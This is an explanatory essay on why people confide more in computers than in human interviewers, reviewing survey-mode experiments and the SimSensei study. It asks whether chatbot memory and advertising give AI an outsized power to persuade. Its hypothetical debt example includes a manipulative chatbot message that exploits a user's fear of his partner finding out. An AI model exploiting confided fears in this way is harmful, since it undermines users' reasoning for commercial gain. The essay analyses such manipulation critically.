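# Why people disclose more to machines, and what that means for AI persuasion

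## The question and the steps between a confidence and its use

Self-disclosure means sharing personal facts, experiences, opinions or feelings. Since the 1990s, survey researchers have found that people often admit more to a computer than to a human interviewer, and many people now confide in chatbots. Some chatbots store what users say and draw on it in later conversations, and some now carry advertising. These developments have raised the worry that people's frankness with machines gives conversational AI an unusual power to persuade or manipulate them.

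Suppose a man owes $9,000 on a credit card and has hidden the debt from his partner. He tells a chatbot about it because he wants help with a budget. Three weeks later he asks the same chatbot how to pay for a car repair, and the reply, or an advertisement beneath it, recommends a personal loan.

Nothing so far shows that anyone has wronged him. If the card charges 24 per cent a year and the loan 12, moving the debt would save him about $1,080 for every year the balance stayed that high, and a friend who knew about the card would be right to mention the loan. But the loan might carry a fee that cancels the saving, or the lender might have paid to appear at a moment when he was unlikely to shop around. He cannot tell from the screen why the loan appeared or whether his confession had anything to do with it.

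The man is fictional, but most of the technology in his story exists. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets paying users in the United States connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. ChatGPT can also save what they mention about money as "financial memories" for later conversations. OpenAI's example is a loan that a user still owes their parents. The company wants people to be able to get a credit card recommendation and apply for the card without leaving the chat. Intuit, an American maker of financial software, already runs an app inside ChatGPT where users can shop for loans that fit their financial profile.

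Advertising is a separate channel. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI began showing ads to American adults on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan on 9 February 2026, and in August it launched them in five more countries, including the United Kingdom and Brazil. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that if the user has personalisation switched on, past chats and stored memories can be used to help select the ad. If it is off, ads are selected using the current conversation and general details such as location. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a version in which users must opt in before anything more personal is used. That difference may be regional, since OpenAI did not at first offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

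The man would probably see no ad on the evening of his confession, but he might see one for a loan in the chat about the car three weeks later, because OpenAI's placement test applies to the conversation in which the ad would appear. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) let approved American advertisers promote personal loans, case by case, and ban ads for debt settlement and debt assistance. They also keep ads out of conversations that reveal serious financial hardship or relationship distress, although a passing reference does not necessarily rule a conversation out. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* reported that OpenAI had loosened its default in April, so that financial advice no longer blocks ads automatically, though an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was not including ads widely in such conversations.

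### Five premises

The worry about a case like this rests on a chain of five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. People tell machines more than they tell people.
2. This holds for today's chatbots, and not only for the survey computers on which researchers first observed it.
3. What people say to a chatbot yields an accurate profile of them.
4. A profile makes influence stronger.
5. Someone with access to the profile has a motive to use it.

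The man's silence at home is weak evidence of a disclosure advantage, the extra sensitive information that people reveal to a machine compared with a human asking the same thing. His partner has the most reason to be hurt by the debt, and he might have told a debt counsellor everything. To find a disclosure advantage, a researcher has to keep the question the same and change only whether a human or a machine asks it.

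The usual reason to expect people to disclose more to machines is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good rather than true ones. Much of that bias is impression management, in which people deliberately shape what they say to control how others see them. They have less reason to do this when no one is observing. But people also deceive themselves, and privacy doesn't correct that. A man who has convinced himself that he will pay off his credit card by Christmas will tell a chatbot so too.

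The second premise needs separate support because a chatbot differs from an on-screen questionnaire. It replies, sometimes warmly, and it may keep a record under the user's account. Either feature could lead people to disclose more or less.

The man stated his debt, so the system can add it to his profile without inferring anything. It would have to infer that he dreads his partner's reaction, or that he would accept poor terms to keep the secret. Working out facts that a person did not state is called attribute inference, and the results can be wrong. Even a stored fact can become outdated. If the system still lists the $9,000 debt after he has repaid it, it has a less accurate record of him than his bank does.

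The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A system may have a great deal of information about someone and be no more persuasive for it, if the arguments that persuade him would persuade anybody. The man needs money for a car, and he might have taken the same loan after reading a generic message.

The last premise is about people and companies. OpenAI considers advertisers' bids when several ads are eligible, so it has a financial interest in showing ads that users respond to. It also says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers never receive chats or memories. If both statements hold, the lender in the story never learns about the hidden debt, and the company that runs the chatbot has both the confidences and the incentive. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the introduction of ads, wrote in a *New York Times* essay that ChatGPT had built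 up "an archive of human candor that has no precedent" (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Hitzig does not consider advertising wrong in itself, but warns in a passage quoted by Futurism that advertising built on that archive could manipulate users. This is an insider's judgement about incentives, so it is relevant to the fifth premise but does not settle the fourth.

The argument as a whole is less likely to hold than any one of its premises. If each of the five premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). That figure slightly understates the argument's strength, because the premises can be partly true and some of them can be bypassed. A company with hundreds of millions of users could hold an enormous store of secrets even if each user were no franker with it than with a friend. If the fourth premise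 fails, a chatbot might still be very persuasive, but for reasons unrelated to what people confide. Rules that limit what a chatbot may remember would then do little to reduce its power to persuade, even if they protected privacy.

### Compared with what?

Whether a power is outsized depends on what it is compared with. Three comparisons matter here, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same chatbot.

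One comparison is with a human persuader, such as a loan broker on the telephone. It is relevant to what changes when companies replace salespeople with software. But we learn little about candour from it, because a broker and a chatbot differ in so many other ways. The chatbot is cheaper, is available at two in the morning, and can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection. If the broker also knows less about the customer, an experiment that simply compares the two can't show which difference caused the result.

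Another comparison is with ad targeting based on browsing and purchase data. Long before people confided in chatbots, advertisers could learn that a person had searched for ways to consolidate debt or visited three lenders' websites. A confession adds something only if it reveals what those data do not, and if the extra information changes what the person does. The man might well have seen a loan ad anyway because of his browsing, but his browsing would be less likely to reveal that he was keeping the debt from his partner.

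To isolate how much personal information adds to an AI's persuasiveness, an experiment should compare the same model on the same task with and without what the system knows about the user. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a chatbot that starts with no information begins to collect some with the user's first message and can adjust its approach as the user replies. An experiment that withholds a stored profile therefore measures what the profile adds to an ordinary conversation, which may be less than the total value of personal information.

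Researchers have mostly pursued these questions separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that compare AI with human persuaders and, separately, experiments on what personalisation adds. Invented figures show why the distinction matters. Suppose 8 people in 100 accept the loan from a broker, 2 in 100 from an ad chosen on browsing data, 14 in 100 from a chatbot that knows nothing about them, and 15 in 100 from a chatbot that remembers the debt. Both chatbots easily beat the broker and the ad, but remembering what people confided adds only one acceptance per 100 people.

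### Persuasion, manipulation and the tailored message

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is unfair persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it. This distinction follows *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind. The paper contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making.

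El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach, who uses rational persuasion when telling a client about the proven health benefits of exercise and manipulation when shaming the client about their body. The same coach may do both in one session, and they concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Appealing to emotion is not always manipulative, since they accept that feelings can properly inform a decision. Deception is one kind of manipulation, but a person can also manipulate someone by playing on their fear without saying anything false.

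Personalisation, or adapting what an AI says to information about the individual user, can be fair or unfair. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation itself, and regard fitting good reasons to the listener as part of rational persuasion. For example, an AI can fairly give someone with a history of burnout the reasons for taking a break from work. But it would be unfair to use frightening messages on someone prone to anxiety, and knowing about the anxiety makes this tactic more likely to work.

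The man with the debt could receive either kind of message. One compares the loan's 12 per cent interest with the card's 24 per cent and gives the saving on $9,000 and the fee. The other reminds him that his partner will see a statement sooner or later and urges him to sign tonight. Both use what he disclosed, and every sentence in both may be true. He can check the figures in the first, but the second uses his dread of his partner finding out to rush him into signing before he checks anything.

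A third possibility is exploitation, which is often lumped in with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as a separate form of influence, and use the term to mean unjustly taking advantage of someone's circumstances. For example, a lender might state its terms plainly but set them very high, knowing that a man with a secret has few other places to turn. A person's confidences could make exploitation easier without any clever wording.

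They also separate harm in the process of influence from harm in its outcome. Manipulation wrongs a person by undermining their reasoning, even when they end up better off. Rational persuasion doesn't undermine their reasoning, but it can still end badly. For example, someone might follow good advice about feeding a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The man might likewise end up with a cheaper debt after a manipulative message, or with a loan he later cannot repay after an honest one.

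Many philosophers define manipulation as something done on purpose, and Akbulut and colleagues keep the word "deliberately" in their account, though it is awkward to apply to software. El-Sayed and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they define manipulative outputs by their likely effect on the reader, so an outsider can judge a message without first deciding whether a chatbot can intend anything. Akbulut and colleagues count how often a model uses manipulative techniques and separately measure whether people change their beliefs or behaviour. They call the second measure persuasive efficacy because people may have changed their minds for good reasons. An experiment that finds a large shift in opinion therefore shows that people were persuaded, but it takes further evidence to show that they were manipulated.

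### Reading the effect sizes

Studies of disclosure and persuasion report their results in several units. Suppose 10 of 100 people take a loan after a general message and 15 of 100 after a tailored one. The difference is 5 percentage points, or five more borrowers per hundred people. An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. In this example, the odds are 15 to 85 and 10 to 90, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.6. The same ratio would raise a 1 per cent rate only to about 1.6 per cent, so an odds ratio means little without the starting rate. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. If average agreement with a claim is 50 on a 100-point scale in one group and 55 in the other, and the standard deviation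 is 25, then d is 0.2, which is conventionally considered small. With bell-shaped scores, a random member of the higher group would outscore a random member of the lower one about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. A 5-point difference in average agreement does not mean that 5 per cent more people agreed, because everyone may have moved a little or a few people a long way.

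## What survey experiments found when computers asked the questions

Researchers who tracked the spread of HIV in the 1990s needed to know how many people injected drugs or had risky sex, but they doubted, with reason, the answers people gave to interviewers. Turner, Ku and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 1998, cited an estimate that women reported only 35 per cent of US abortions in face-to-face interviews. Survey designers therefore tried having computers ask the questions instead.

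Survey experiments with computers measured a mode effect, a difference in answers caused by how questions are asked rather than by who answers them. These experiments are the best early evidence that people tell machines more than they tell people. But many of them compared the computer with a paper form instead of a human interviewer, and the size of the effect depends a good deal on which comparison the researchers made.

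### How ACASI works

Audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI) is usually one part of a longer visit. An interviewer asks the ordinary questions aloud, then hands over a computer with headphones and explains how to use it. The respondent sees each question and its possible answers on the screen while a recorded voice reads them out, and chooses an answer by touching the screen or pressing a key. *Development and Evaluation of an Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interviewing System* (Wilson, Litavecz and Goco, 2007) describes a handheld version that highlights the chosen answer and reads it back so that the respondent can catch a mistake.

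Respondents hear recorded questions through headphones and answer by pressing keys, so a parent or partner in the room can't overhear the question or the answer. The interviewer can't hear the answer either, and can't see it if seated out of view of the screen. The recording also helps people who read poorly, who would otherwise need someone to read the questions to them. But the organisation running the survey still receives every answer, and respondents have to trust its promises about how it will use their answers.

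The interviewer also stays in the room, which makes ACASI less private than it sounds. West and Peytcheva (2014), in *Can Interviewer Behaviors During ACASI Affect Data Quality?*, examined 22,682 interviews that 108 interviewers conducted for an American survey on family life between 2006 and 2010. Some interviewers helped respondents with the computer in fewer than 5 per cent of their interviews and others in as many as half. Among respondents who got help, 16.3 per cent reported using marijuana at least twice in the past year, compared with 21.4 per cent of those who did not. The gap was similar between respondents whose screen the interviewer could see (15.8 per cent) and those whose screen she could not (20.8 per cent).

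Respondents were not randomly assigned to receive help, and people who need help with a computer may differ in other ways too. When West and Peytcheva adjusted for age, sex, education and ethnicity, the difference linked to help remained, but the one linked to a visible screen did not. Unexpectedly, when the interviewer could see the screen, about 14 per cent of women said that their first intercourse was not consensual, compared with 8 per cent when she couldn't. They suggest that some women may have wanted the interviewer's sympathy, which would mean that people sometimes disclose because another person is there.

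### A threefold difference among adolescent boys

Turner and colleagues reported the best-known ACASI experiment in *Science*. They randomly assigned 1,690 respondents from the 1995 National Survey of Adolescent Males to either ACASI or a self-completed paper questionnaire. The boys who used the computer were at least three times as likely to report sex with another male, injecting drugs, or sexual contact with someone who injected drugs. For sex with another male, the rates were 1.5 per cent on paper and 5.5 per cent on the computer, according to IGF Culture Watch's *Kinsey, Computers and Kids* (1999), a column sharply critical of the study.

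The experiment compared two private ways of answering, neither of which required the boys to tell an interviewer anything. It therefore didn't measure how much more a boy would admit to a computer than to an adult face to face.

The threefold ratio also makes the difference sound larger than it is in numbers of people. Suppose 6 per cent of boys have done something they want to hide. If 30 per cent of those boys admit it on paper and 90 per cent admit it to a computer, the reported rates are 1.8 and 5.4 per cent. The second rate is three times the first, but the difference is only 36 boys in every 1,000. For more common behaviour, a much smaller ratio can mean more additional admissions. If 60 per cent of boys have drunk alcohol, and the share who admit it rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the reported rate rises from 48 to 54 per cent. The ratio is only about 1.1, but 60 more boys in every 1,000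 admit to drinking.

A large ratio for a rare behaviour can therefore come from only a few people. If half of the sample in the *Science* study had used paper, the 1.5 per cent would be about 13 boys. The ratio is still informative about the boys with the secret, because in the example there are 60 of them in each thousand, and 36 of those would disclose it on a computer but not on paper.

When the true rate is close to zero, a few careless or joking answers can also look like greater honesty. The column's figures allow a rough check, because they break the 5.5 per cent down into six sexual acts, the rarest of which was reported by 0.8 per cent. A boy who said yes to everything as a joke would be counted in that 0.8 per cent. Boys who pressed keys at random would say yes to about half of the questions, so they could make up at most 1.6 per cent of the group. Even on the worst assumption,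 these two kinds of bad answer explain less than half of the 4-percentage-point gap.

Some boys may still have lied selectively. IGF Culture Watch notes that nearly 4 per cent of the boys said someone had paid them for sex, and that most of those said the payer was a woman. The columnist finds this very hard to believe and takes it as a sign that some boys were lying to the computer too.

Reading ability may also explain some of the difference between paper and computer answers. Among boys who were behind their normal grade at school, none reported sex with males on the paper survey, while 6.2 per cent did on the computer. The columnist attributes this to stronger stigma among the less educated. But a boy who struggles with a written form might also tick "no" to finish it, and ACASI would have read the question aloud to him. To the extent that this happened, the computer made the survey easier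 to understand rather than making boys franker. The group was presumably small, so the zero is weak evidence for either explanation.

### When the computer replaces a human voice

A telephone version of ACASI gives a cleaner comparison with a human interviewer. A recorded voice asks the questions and the respondent answers on the keypad. Researchers studying sexual behaviour and disease randomly assigned 1,543 adults from a national US sample and 744 from Baltimore, all aged 18 to 45, to either the recording or a human interviewer.

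Villarroel, Turner and colleagues (2006), in *Same-gender sex in the United States*, found that people who answered recorded questions were 1.5 to 1.6 times as likely to report same-sex attraction, sexual experience or genital contact as those who answered a human interviewer. The effect was larger in places that had historically been less tolerant of such behaviour (odds ratio 2.5) and in households with children (odds ratio 3.0). Both results make sense if people worry about being judged or overheard. For example, a parent who answers a human interviewer has to say "yes" out loud when a child may be listening.

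For behaviour that was mostly heterosexual, the effects were generally smaller. *Improving epidemiological surveys of sexual behaviour conducted by telephone* (Turner, Al-Tayyib and colleagues, 2009) reports odds ratios of 1.36 for receiving oral sex, 1.45 for having sexual difficulties and 2.00 for recent anal sex. Some answers went the other way. People were less likely to tell the recording that they had a main sex partner (an odds ratio of 0.56), and men were more likely to tell it that they had not had intercourse by ages 20 to 24. A man may be embarrassed to tell a stranger that he is inexperienced or single, so more privacy can increase disclosure even when it lowers the reported rate of something that people like to claim.

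*The reporting of sensitive behavior by adolescents* (Mensch, Hewett and Erulkar, 2003) compared audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI) with face-to-face and self-administered interviews among more than 6,000 unmarried adolescents in two Kenyan districts, Nyeri and Kisumu. The researchers assumed that girls understate their sexual experience in front of an interviewer and boys exaggerate theirs, so they expected girls to report more premarital sex with ACASI and boys to report less. The interview method substantially affected reported premarital sex, but not always in the expected direction. Girls in Nyeri did not follow the pattern. The results for girls in Kisumu were considerably more promising, and boys there mostly answered as expected, although not every difference was statistically significant.

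So the same team, using the same three methods, got different results in two districts of one country. The abstract offers no explanation, but work elsewhere in Africa suggests that some respondents found the computer an obstacle and still worried about how they came across. *Interviewing adolescent girls about sexual and reproductive health*, a study in Zambia, reports that people involved in a trial did not think girls would necessarily be more truthful when left alone with the questions. They suspected that girls who had trouble with the language or the tablet avoided asking for help because they feared the research staff would think them slow. In a Zimbabwean study cited there, adolescents admitted that they had sometimes answered ACASI questions they did not understand, because they were embarrassed to ask.

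Across a wider set of countries, people usually disclosed more to a computer. *Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes* (Phoo, Lobo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 20 studies from Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, 17 of which compared audio computer-assisted self-interviews (ACASI) with face-to-face interviews. In ten of the 14 comparisons on having several sexual partners, ACASI respondents reported more. They reported the same in two and less in two. They were also more likely to report forced sex and sex in exchange for money. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to calculate an average effect. In half of them, the same participants answered in more than one survey mode, so an earlier answer could have influenced a later one.

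### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Several teams have published meta-analyses that average the results of many studies of computer questionnaires. Their average effects range from almost zero to more than half a standard deviation. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team compared with the computer and what kind of answer it counted.

*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994. People disclosed more on computers by an average of 0.33 standard deviations, or 0.21 without six outlying studies. The average combines comparisons with face-to-face interviews, where the difference was 0.62, and with paper forms, where it was 0.20. At those sizes, a random person at a computer would disclose more than a random person in an interview about 67 per cent of the time, and more than a random person filling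 in a paper form about 56 per cent of the time.

The effect also shrank over time, from an average of 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to 0.44 in those from 1987 to 1991. By 1992–94 it had fallen significantly below both. Weisband and Kiesler had predicted a decline as people grew used to computers and learned the risks of typing secrets into them, but they found no clear support for this when they compared students, who presumably knew computers better, with other adults. They also mention that early programs often did not let people go back and change an answer, so some respondents may have accidentally disclosed things they would have crossed out on paper.

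Later teams that compared computers only with paper often found very little difference. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) reports that Richman and colleagues (1999) found small, generally nonsignificant advantages for the computer. Dodou and de Winter (2014) reached the same conclusion as the title of their meta-analysis, *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys*. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* reports an overall difference of 0.01 across measures of social desirability, personality and mental health problems.

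These reviews mostly cover questionnaires about what a person is like. On a social desirability scale, for instance, people say whether they agree with statements that are too good to be true, such as that they have never told a lie. Unlike admitting to heroin use, answering such a question honestly carries little risk for most people, so extra privacy can do little to change their answers.

Gnambs and Kaspar therefore restricted their own meta-analysis to undesirable behaviour: drug and alcohol use, sex, delinquency, and experiences such as abuse or attempted suicide. They pooled 460 results from 48 samples with more than 125,000 respondents, mostly teenagers and young adults, and again compared computers only with paper. The computer raised reporting by a factor of 1.19. They call this an odds ratio, though the formula they give divides one percentage by the other. Either way, if 10 per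 cent of people report a behaviour on paper, a little under 12 per cent would report it on a computer. An odds ratio of 1.19 is equivalent to a Cohen's d of only about 0.1.

The factor was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for drugs, alcohol and tobacco. It was 1.14 for delinquency and 1.07 for abuse and attempted suicide, but neither differed significantly from no effect. In the American samples, the gap between computer and paper was larger for more sensitive behaviours. Headphones and a recorded voice had no measurable additional effect, although most of the samples probably contained few people who had trouble reading.

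The *Science* study is an outlier. Its threefold differences came from a few rare and heavily stigmatised behaviours in one 1995 survey of boys, and they are far above the average of 1.29 for sexual behaviour. Computers usually make much less difference than that study alone would suggest. They do seem to make some difference for illegal drugs and stigmatised sex, which a reader who knows only the reviews of personality questionnaires would miss.

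### Is a higher rate a truer one?

So far, more reporting has counted as more disclosure, which is right only if the extra reports are true. Survey researchers commonly assume they are, and evidence about surveys in general gives that assumption some support. In a meta-analysis of 38 studies that checked answers against outside evidence, surveys missed an estimated 42 per cent of sensitive behaviours (cited in Robertson, 2018). If surveys err mostly by missing behaviours, a method that elicits more reports is probably more accurate.

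But a reported rate doesn't show how many of the admissions are true. In the example above, 5.4 per cent of boys gave the embarrassing answer on the computer and the true rate was 6 per cent. Those 5.4 per cent could all be true admissions, or 4.5 per cent could be true admissions and 0.9 per cent jokes or slips. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know what each respondent really did.

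*Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau, 2008) reports a survey that asked recent graduates of a university about potentially sensitive matters, such as poor grades, and checked their answers against the university's records. The researchers randomly assigned each graduate to a telephone interviewer, an automated voice system or a web form. According to Gnambs and Kaspar, graduates who used the web form concealed bad grades and low averages significantly less often than those who spoke to an interviewer. Robertson adds that some graduates still left out failing or near-failing grades that were on their record.

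This is good evidence that removing an interviewer makes people more truthful, at least when educated people are asked about something mildly embarrassing. It doesn't show that a computer gets truer answers than paper, because none of the graduates filled in a paper form. A study in Thailand, which Gnambs and Kaspar also describe, compared the two by checking reports of drug use against biological tests. Answers given on a computer were more accurate than those on paper, but the analysis was only descriptive. In another study they cite, people's reports of risky sex predicted their infections better when given through ACASI than in a personal interview.

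Computer surveys have also produced answers that are hard to believe. Van der Elst and colleagues (2009), in *Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment*, put the same questions to 139 women and 259 men near Mombasa in Kenya, many of them sex workers, once by ACASI and once face to face. Some differences look like candour. For example, 10.8 per cent of the men told the computer that they had injected drugs, against 2.3 per cent face to face. But 49.3 per cent of the women told the computer that they had paid for sex, against 5.8 per cent face to face. Many of them probably misunderstood the question as asking whether they had been paid for sex, a mistake that an interviewer would have noticed.

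The same participants reported anal sex, sex work and sex between men less often on the computer. The researchers were recruiting people with these behaviours for an HIV trial, so some volunteers may have overstated them to staff to get in. If so, the lower figures were more accurate. Most of the volunteers (79 per cent of the women and 70 per cent of the men) thought people answered the computer more honestly, but that can't be right for every question.

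Opinions are harder to check than behaviour, because there is no record of what somebody really thinks. *Social Desirability in Stereotype Measures* discusses an American survey in which ACASI respondents expressed more negative views of Black people than respondents who answered aloud. Negative views of White people rose by a similar amount, and the ACASI answers were no better at predicting other things about the respondents. The difference may therefore reflect how people use a rating scale on a screen rather than hidden prejudice.

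Gnambs and Kaspar cite research in which completely anonymous people reported more undesirable behaviour but less accurately, possibly because they no longer felt accountable for their answers. The extra admissions in these experiments are probably mostly true when they concern a clear, shameful fact and the respondent understands the question. When the behaviour is rare, the wording is confusing or the question asks for an opinion, a higher number is much weaker evidence that people answered more honestly.

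### How much is privacy and how much is the machine

Paper and computer forms both remove the interviewer, but only the computer form adds a machine, so we can estimate how much each change contributes by subtraction. In Weisband and Kiesler's figures, the computer's advantage was 0.62 over a face-to-face interview and 0.20 over paper. The remaining 0.42, about two thirds of the total, would then come from removing the interviewer. This estimate is crude because only six of the 39 studies made both comparisons.

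The pattern is similar for drug use. Gnambs and Kaspar report an earlier estimate that letting people fill in the survey themselves, rather than answer an interviewer, raised reports of illegal drug use by a factor of about 1.3. They found that using a computer instead of paper raised reports of drug, alcohol and tobacco use together by a factor of 1.17. If 10 per cent of people would admit drug use to an interviewer, about 13 per cent would admit it on paper and about 15 per cent on a computer, so three of the five extra percentage points would come from removing the interviewer. For sexual behaviour, the computer's share of the increase could be larger, since the factor of 1.29 over paper is not far below the 1.5 to 1.6 that Villarroel and colleagues found over a human interviewer. But their interviewers worked by telephone, and people may find it easier to talk to someone on the phone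 than to an interviewer in their home.

Some of the extra disclosure attributed to the computer may also be due to privacy. Somebody could pick up a completed paper form, whereas an answer on a screen disappears when the next question appears. In one experiment that Gnambs and Kaspar discuss, people considered paper and computers equally anonymous but thought others were less likely to see their answers on the computer. In the American samples, the predicted factor was 1.61 when respondents were alone and only 1.18 when others were answering nearby and might glance at the screen.

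So most of the disclosure advantage in these experiments probably came from privacy, and a smaller part from the computer itself. The computer's part nearly disappears when the questions are harmless. Gnambs and Kaspar included only anonymous surveys, because earlier research had suggested that the computer's advantage over paper is limited to them. Nobody in their studies talked to a chatbot or an animated interviewer, and no company kept the answers under the respondent's name. If the man with the hidden $9,000 debt had taken part, he would have been more likely to admit it on a screen than to an interviewer, but only a little more likely than on an anonymous paper form.

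## Why a machine can get franker answers, and when it does not

Privacy seems to account for most of the extra frankness in computer surveys, and a lack of it can inhibit people in at least two ways. They may hold back because someone is in the room with them, or because someone out of sight is forming an opinion of them as they speak. Chatbots and animated interviewers can also affect frankness by replying, since a well-timed reply can encourage people to keep talking. To separate these influences, researchers built interviewers with human faces and varied what people believed about who was controlling them.

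### Presence, judgement and rapport

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three influences on how honestly people answer. "Mere presence" means another person is in the room. "Mere belief" means people think someone is observing and judging their answers at that moment, whether or not anyone is. Rapport is the ease and connection people feel when a conversation goes well. The first two tend to make people hold back, while rapport tends to make them say more.

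Most ways of asking questions combine these influences, so switching from one to another usually changes several at once.

| Way of asking | Someone in the room | Someone thought to be judging now | Rapport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face interview | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Telephone interview | No | Yes | Some |
| Face-to-face interview with a sealed written answer | Yes | No | Usually |
| Paper or computer form, completed alone | No | No | Little |
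| Animated interviewer, said to be run by a person elsewhere | No | Yes | Some |
| Animated interviewer, said to be automatic | No | No | Some |

When a form replaces an interviewer, the respondent loses both a possible critic and a sympathetic listener. A survey experiment that makes this swap measures only the net effect of losing both.

A sealed-envelope technique that Gratch and colleagues describe shows that judgement affects how honestly people answer, even when the interviewer is present either way. The interviewer asks the question aloud, but the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet, which goes into a sealed envelope. People answer more honestly this way than aloud, although they know that someone will eventually read the sheet.

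Rapport is harder to vary on its own, because a warm interviewer and a cold one differ in many ways. It is easier with a virtual human, an animated character that conducts a spoken interview, because its designers can decide exactly when it nods. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which such a character nodded or murmured "mhm" either at suitable moments or at random. People felt more rapport and disclosed more when the timing fitted what they were saying.

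If all this is right, a virtual human should get franker answers than either an interviewer or a form, because it could offer some of the interviewer's rapport with nobody there to judge.

### What people believed about SimSensei

A laboratory at the University of Southern California developed SimSensei, a virtual human, to screen people for mental health problems. It starts with easy questions, such as where the person comes from. It then asks about symptoms such as poor sleep, and ends with something pleasant, such as what the person is most proud of. It can ask for more detail, nod and express sympathy.

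Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist and randomly told them one of two things about the character they would talk to. Some heard that artificial intelligence would choose its responses. Others heard that a colleague in another room would control it like a puppet, watching and listening to them and choosing from a set of recorded questions. The researchers promised everyone anonymity, and each participant was alone in the room.

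The researchers also varied who actually controlled the character. In some sessions a hidden operator decided when it should speak, ask a follow-up question or nod (a "Wizard of Oz" setup). In the others, software made those choices. This created four groups, two that were told the truth about who was in control and two that were not. The design mattered because the software made more mistakes. If everyone who expected a computer had also been interviewed by the software, the researchers could not have separated the effect of that belief from the effect of a worse conversation.

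After the interview, participants filled in questionnaires, including one on fear of negative evaluation, such as whether they had been afraid that the interviewer would notice their shortcomings. Those who believed a computer controlled the interviewer averaged 16.5 points, and those who believed an operator did averaged 18.6 (p = 0.03, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred if the belief made no difference). On a scale of impression management, the averages were 56.3 and 59.8, a barely significant difference (p = 0.05). Self-deception did not differ significantly, as one would expect if privacy does not reduce it.

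People's fear depended on whether they thought someone was watching, and hardly at all on who was really in control. Fear averaged 17.2 with a hidden operator and 18.0 with software, although people found the operator's version easier to use.

The effect on fear was probably smaller than the Cohen's d of 0.75 given in the paper, because the paper's averages and test result imply a d of about 0.4. At that size, there is about a 61 per cent chance that a random person who believed they were dealing with the operator would be more fearful than a random person who believed they were dealing with the computer.

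### The people who did not believe it

The researchers analysed 154 of the 239 recruits, 77 for each explanation. They dropped 21 sessions because the operator had found out what the participant believed, and nine because the software failed. The remaining exclusions were between 55 and 64 people whose answers contradicted the explanation they had heard when they were asked at the end whether a computer or a human had controlled the character.

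Dropping people who did not believe the story may have made the two groups differ, though it seems reasonable in an experiment about belief. Random assignment makes groups alike only as long as everyone stays in, and these exclusions removed about a quarter of the recruits because of something they said afterwards. People who doubt that a computer is in charge may differ from people who doubt that a human is.

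An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose each explanation goes to 100 people. Half are self-conscious and score 20 on fear, and half are relaxed and score 15, whichever explanation they hear. Self-conscious people readily believe that someone is watching, so all 50 of them accept the explanation about the operator, but only 25 of the relaxed people do. All 50 relaxed people accept the explanation about the computer, but only 25 of the self-conscious people do. After the doubters are excluded, the average fear is 18.3 in the operator group and 16.7 in the computer group. That gap of 1.7 points is most of the 2.1 that the researchers found, even though the explanations in this example changed no one's fear.

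The example assumes a strong link between self-consciousness and suspicion, and a weaker link would explain less. The same bias could also arise because participants were asked who was in control after the interview, so some may have inferred the answer from how they felt. Someone who had felt judged might reasonably conclude that a human was in control. A cleaner analysis would keep all participants in their original groups. It would probably understate the effect of belief, because it would include people who never held the belief, but it would not create an effect where none existed.

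The experiment also measured how people felt about disclosing, not what they disclosed. Comments that participants volunteered suggest that these feelings affected what they said. One who had been told about the operator complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Lucas and colleagues also cite a 2014 paper from the same laboratory in which people gave more personal details when told that the character was autonomous. Believing that a person is judging them live probably makes people more guarded, but how much more is uncertain. The comparison between two groups of 77 is weaker evidence than a fully randomised one would be.

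### Symptoms after a deployment

Every participant in the SimSensei experiment met the same friendly character, so the experiment could not show whether the friendliness helped. Lucas and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing a virtual human with a form.

American service members fill in an official health questionnaire when they return from a deployment, and their answers go into their military records. Many worry that they will lose a posting or a security clearance if they admit to post-traumatic stress. The researchers put three of the form's questions, about unwanted memories, avoidance and being constantly on guard, to members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan. Each member answered them on the official form, on an anonymised copy and in conversation with a virtual human.

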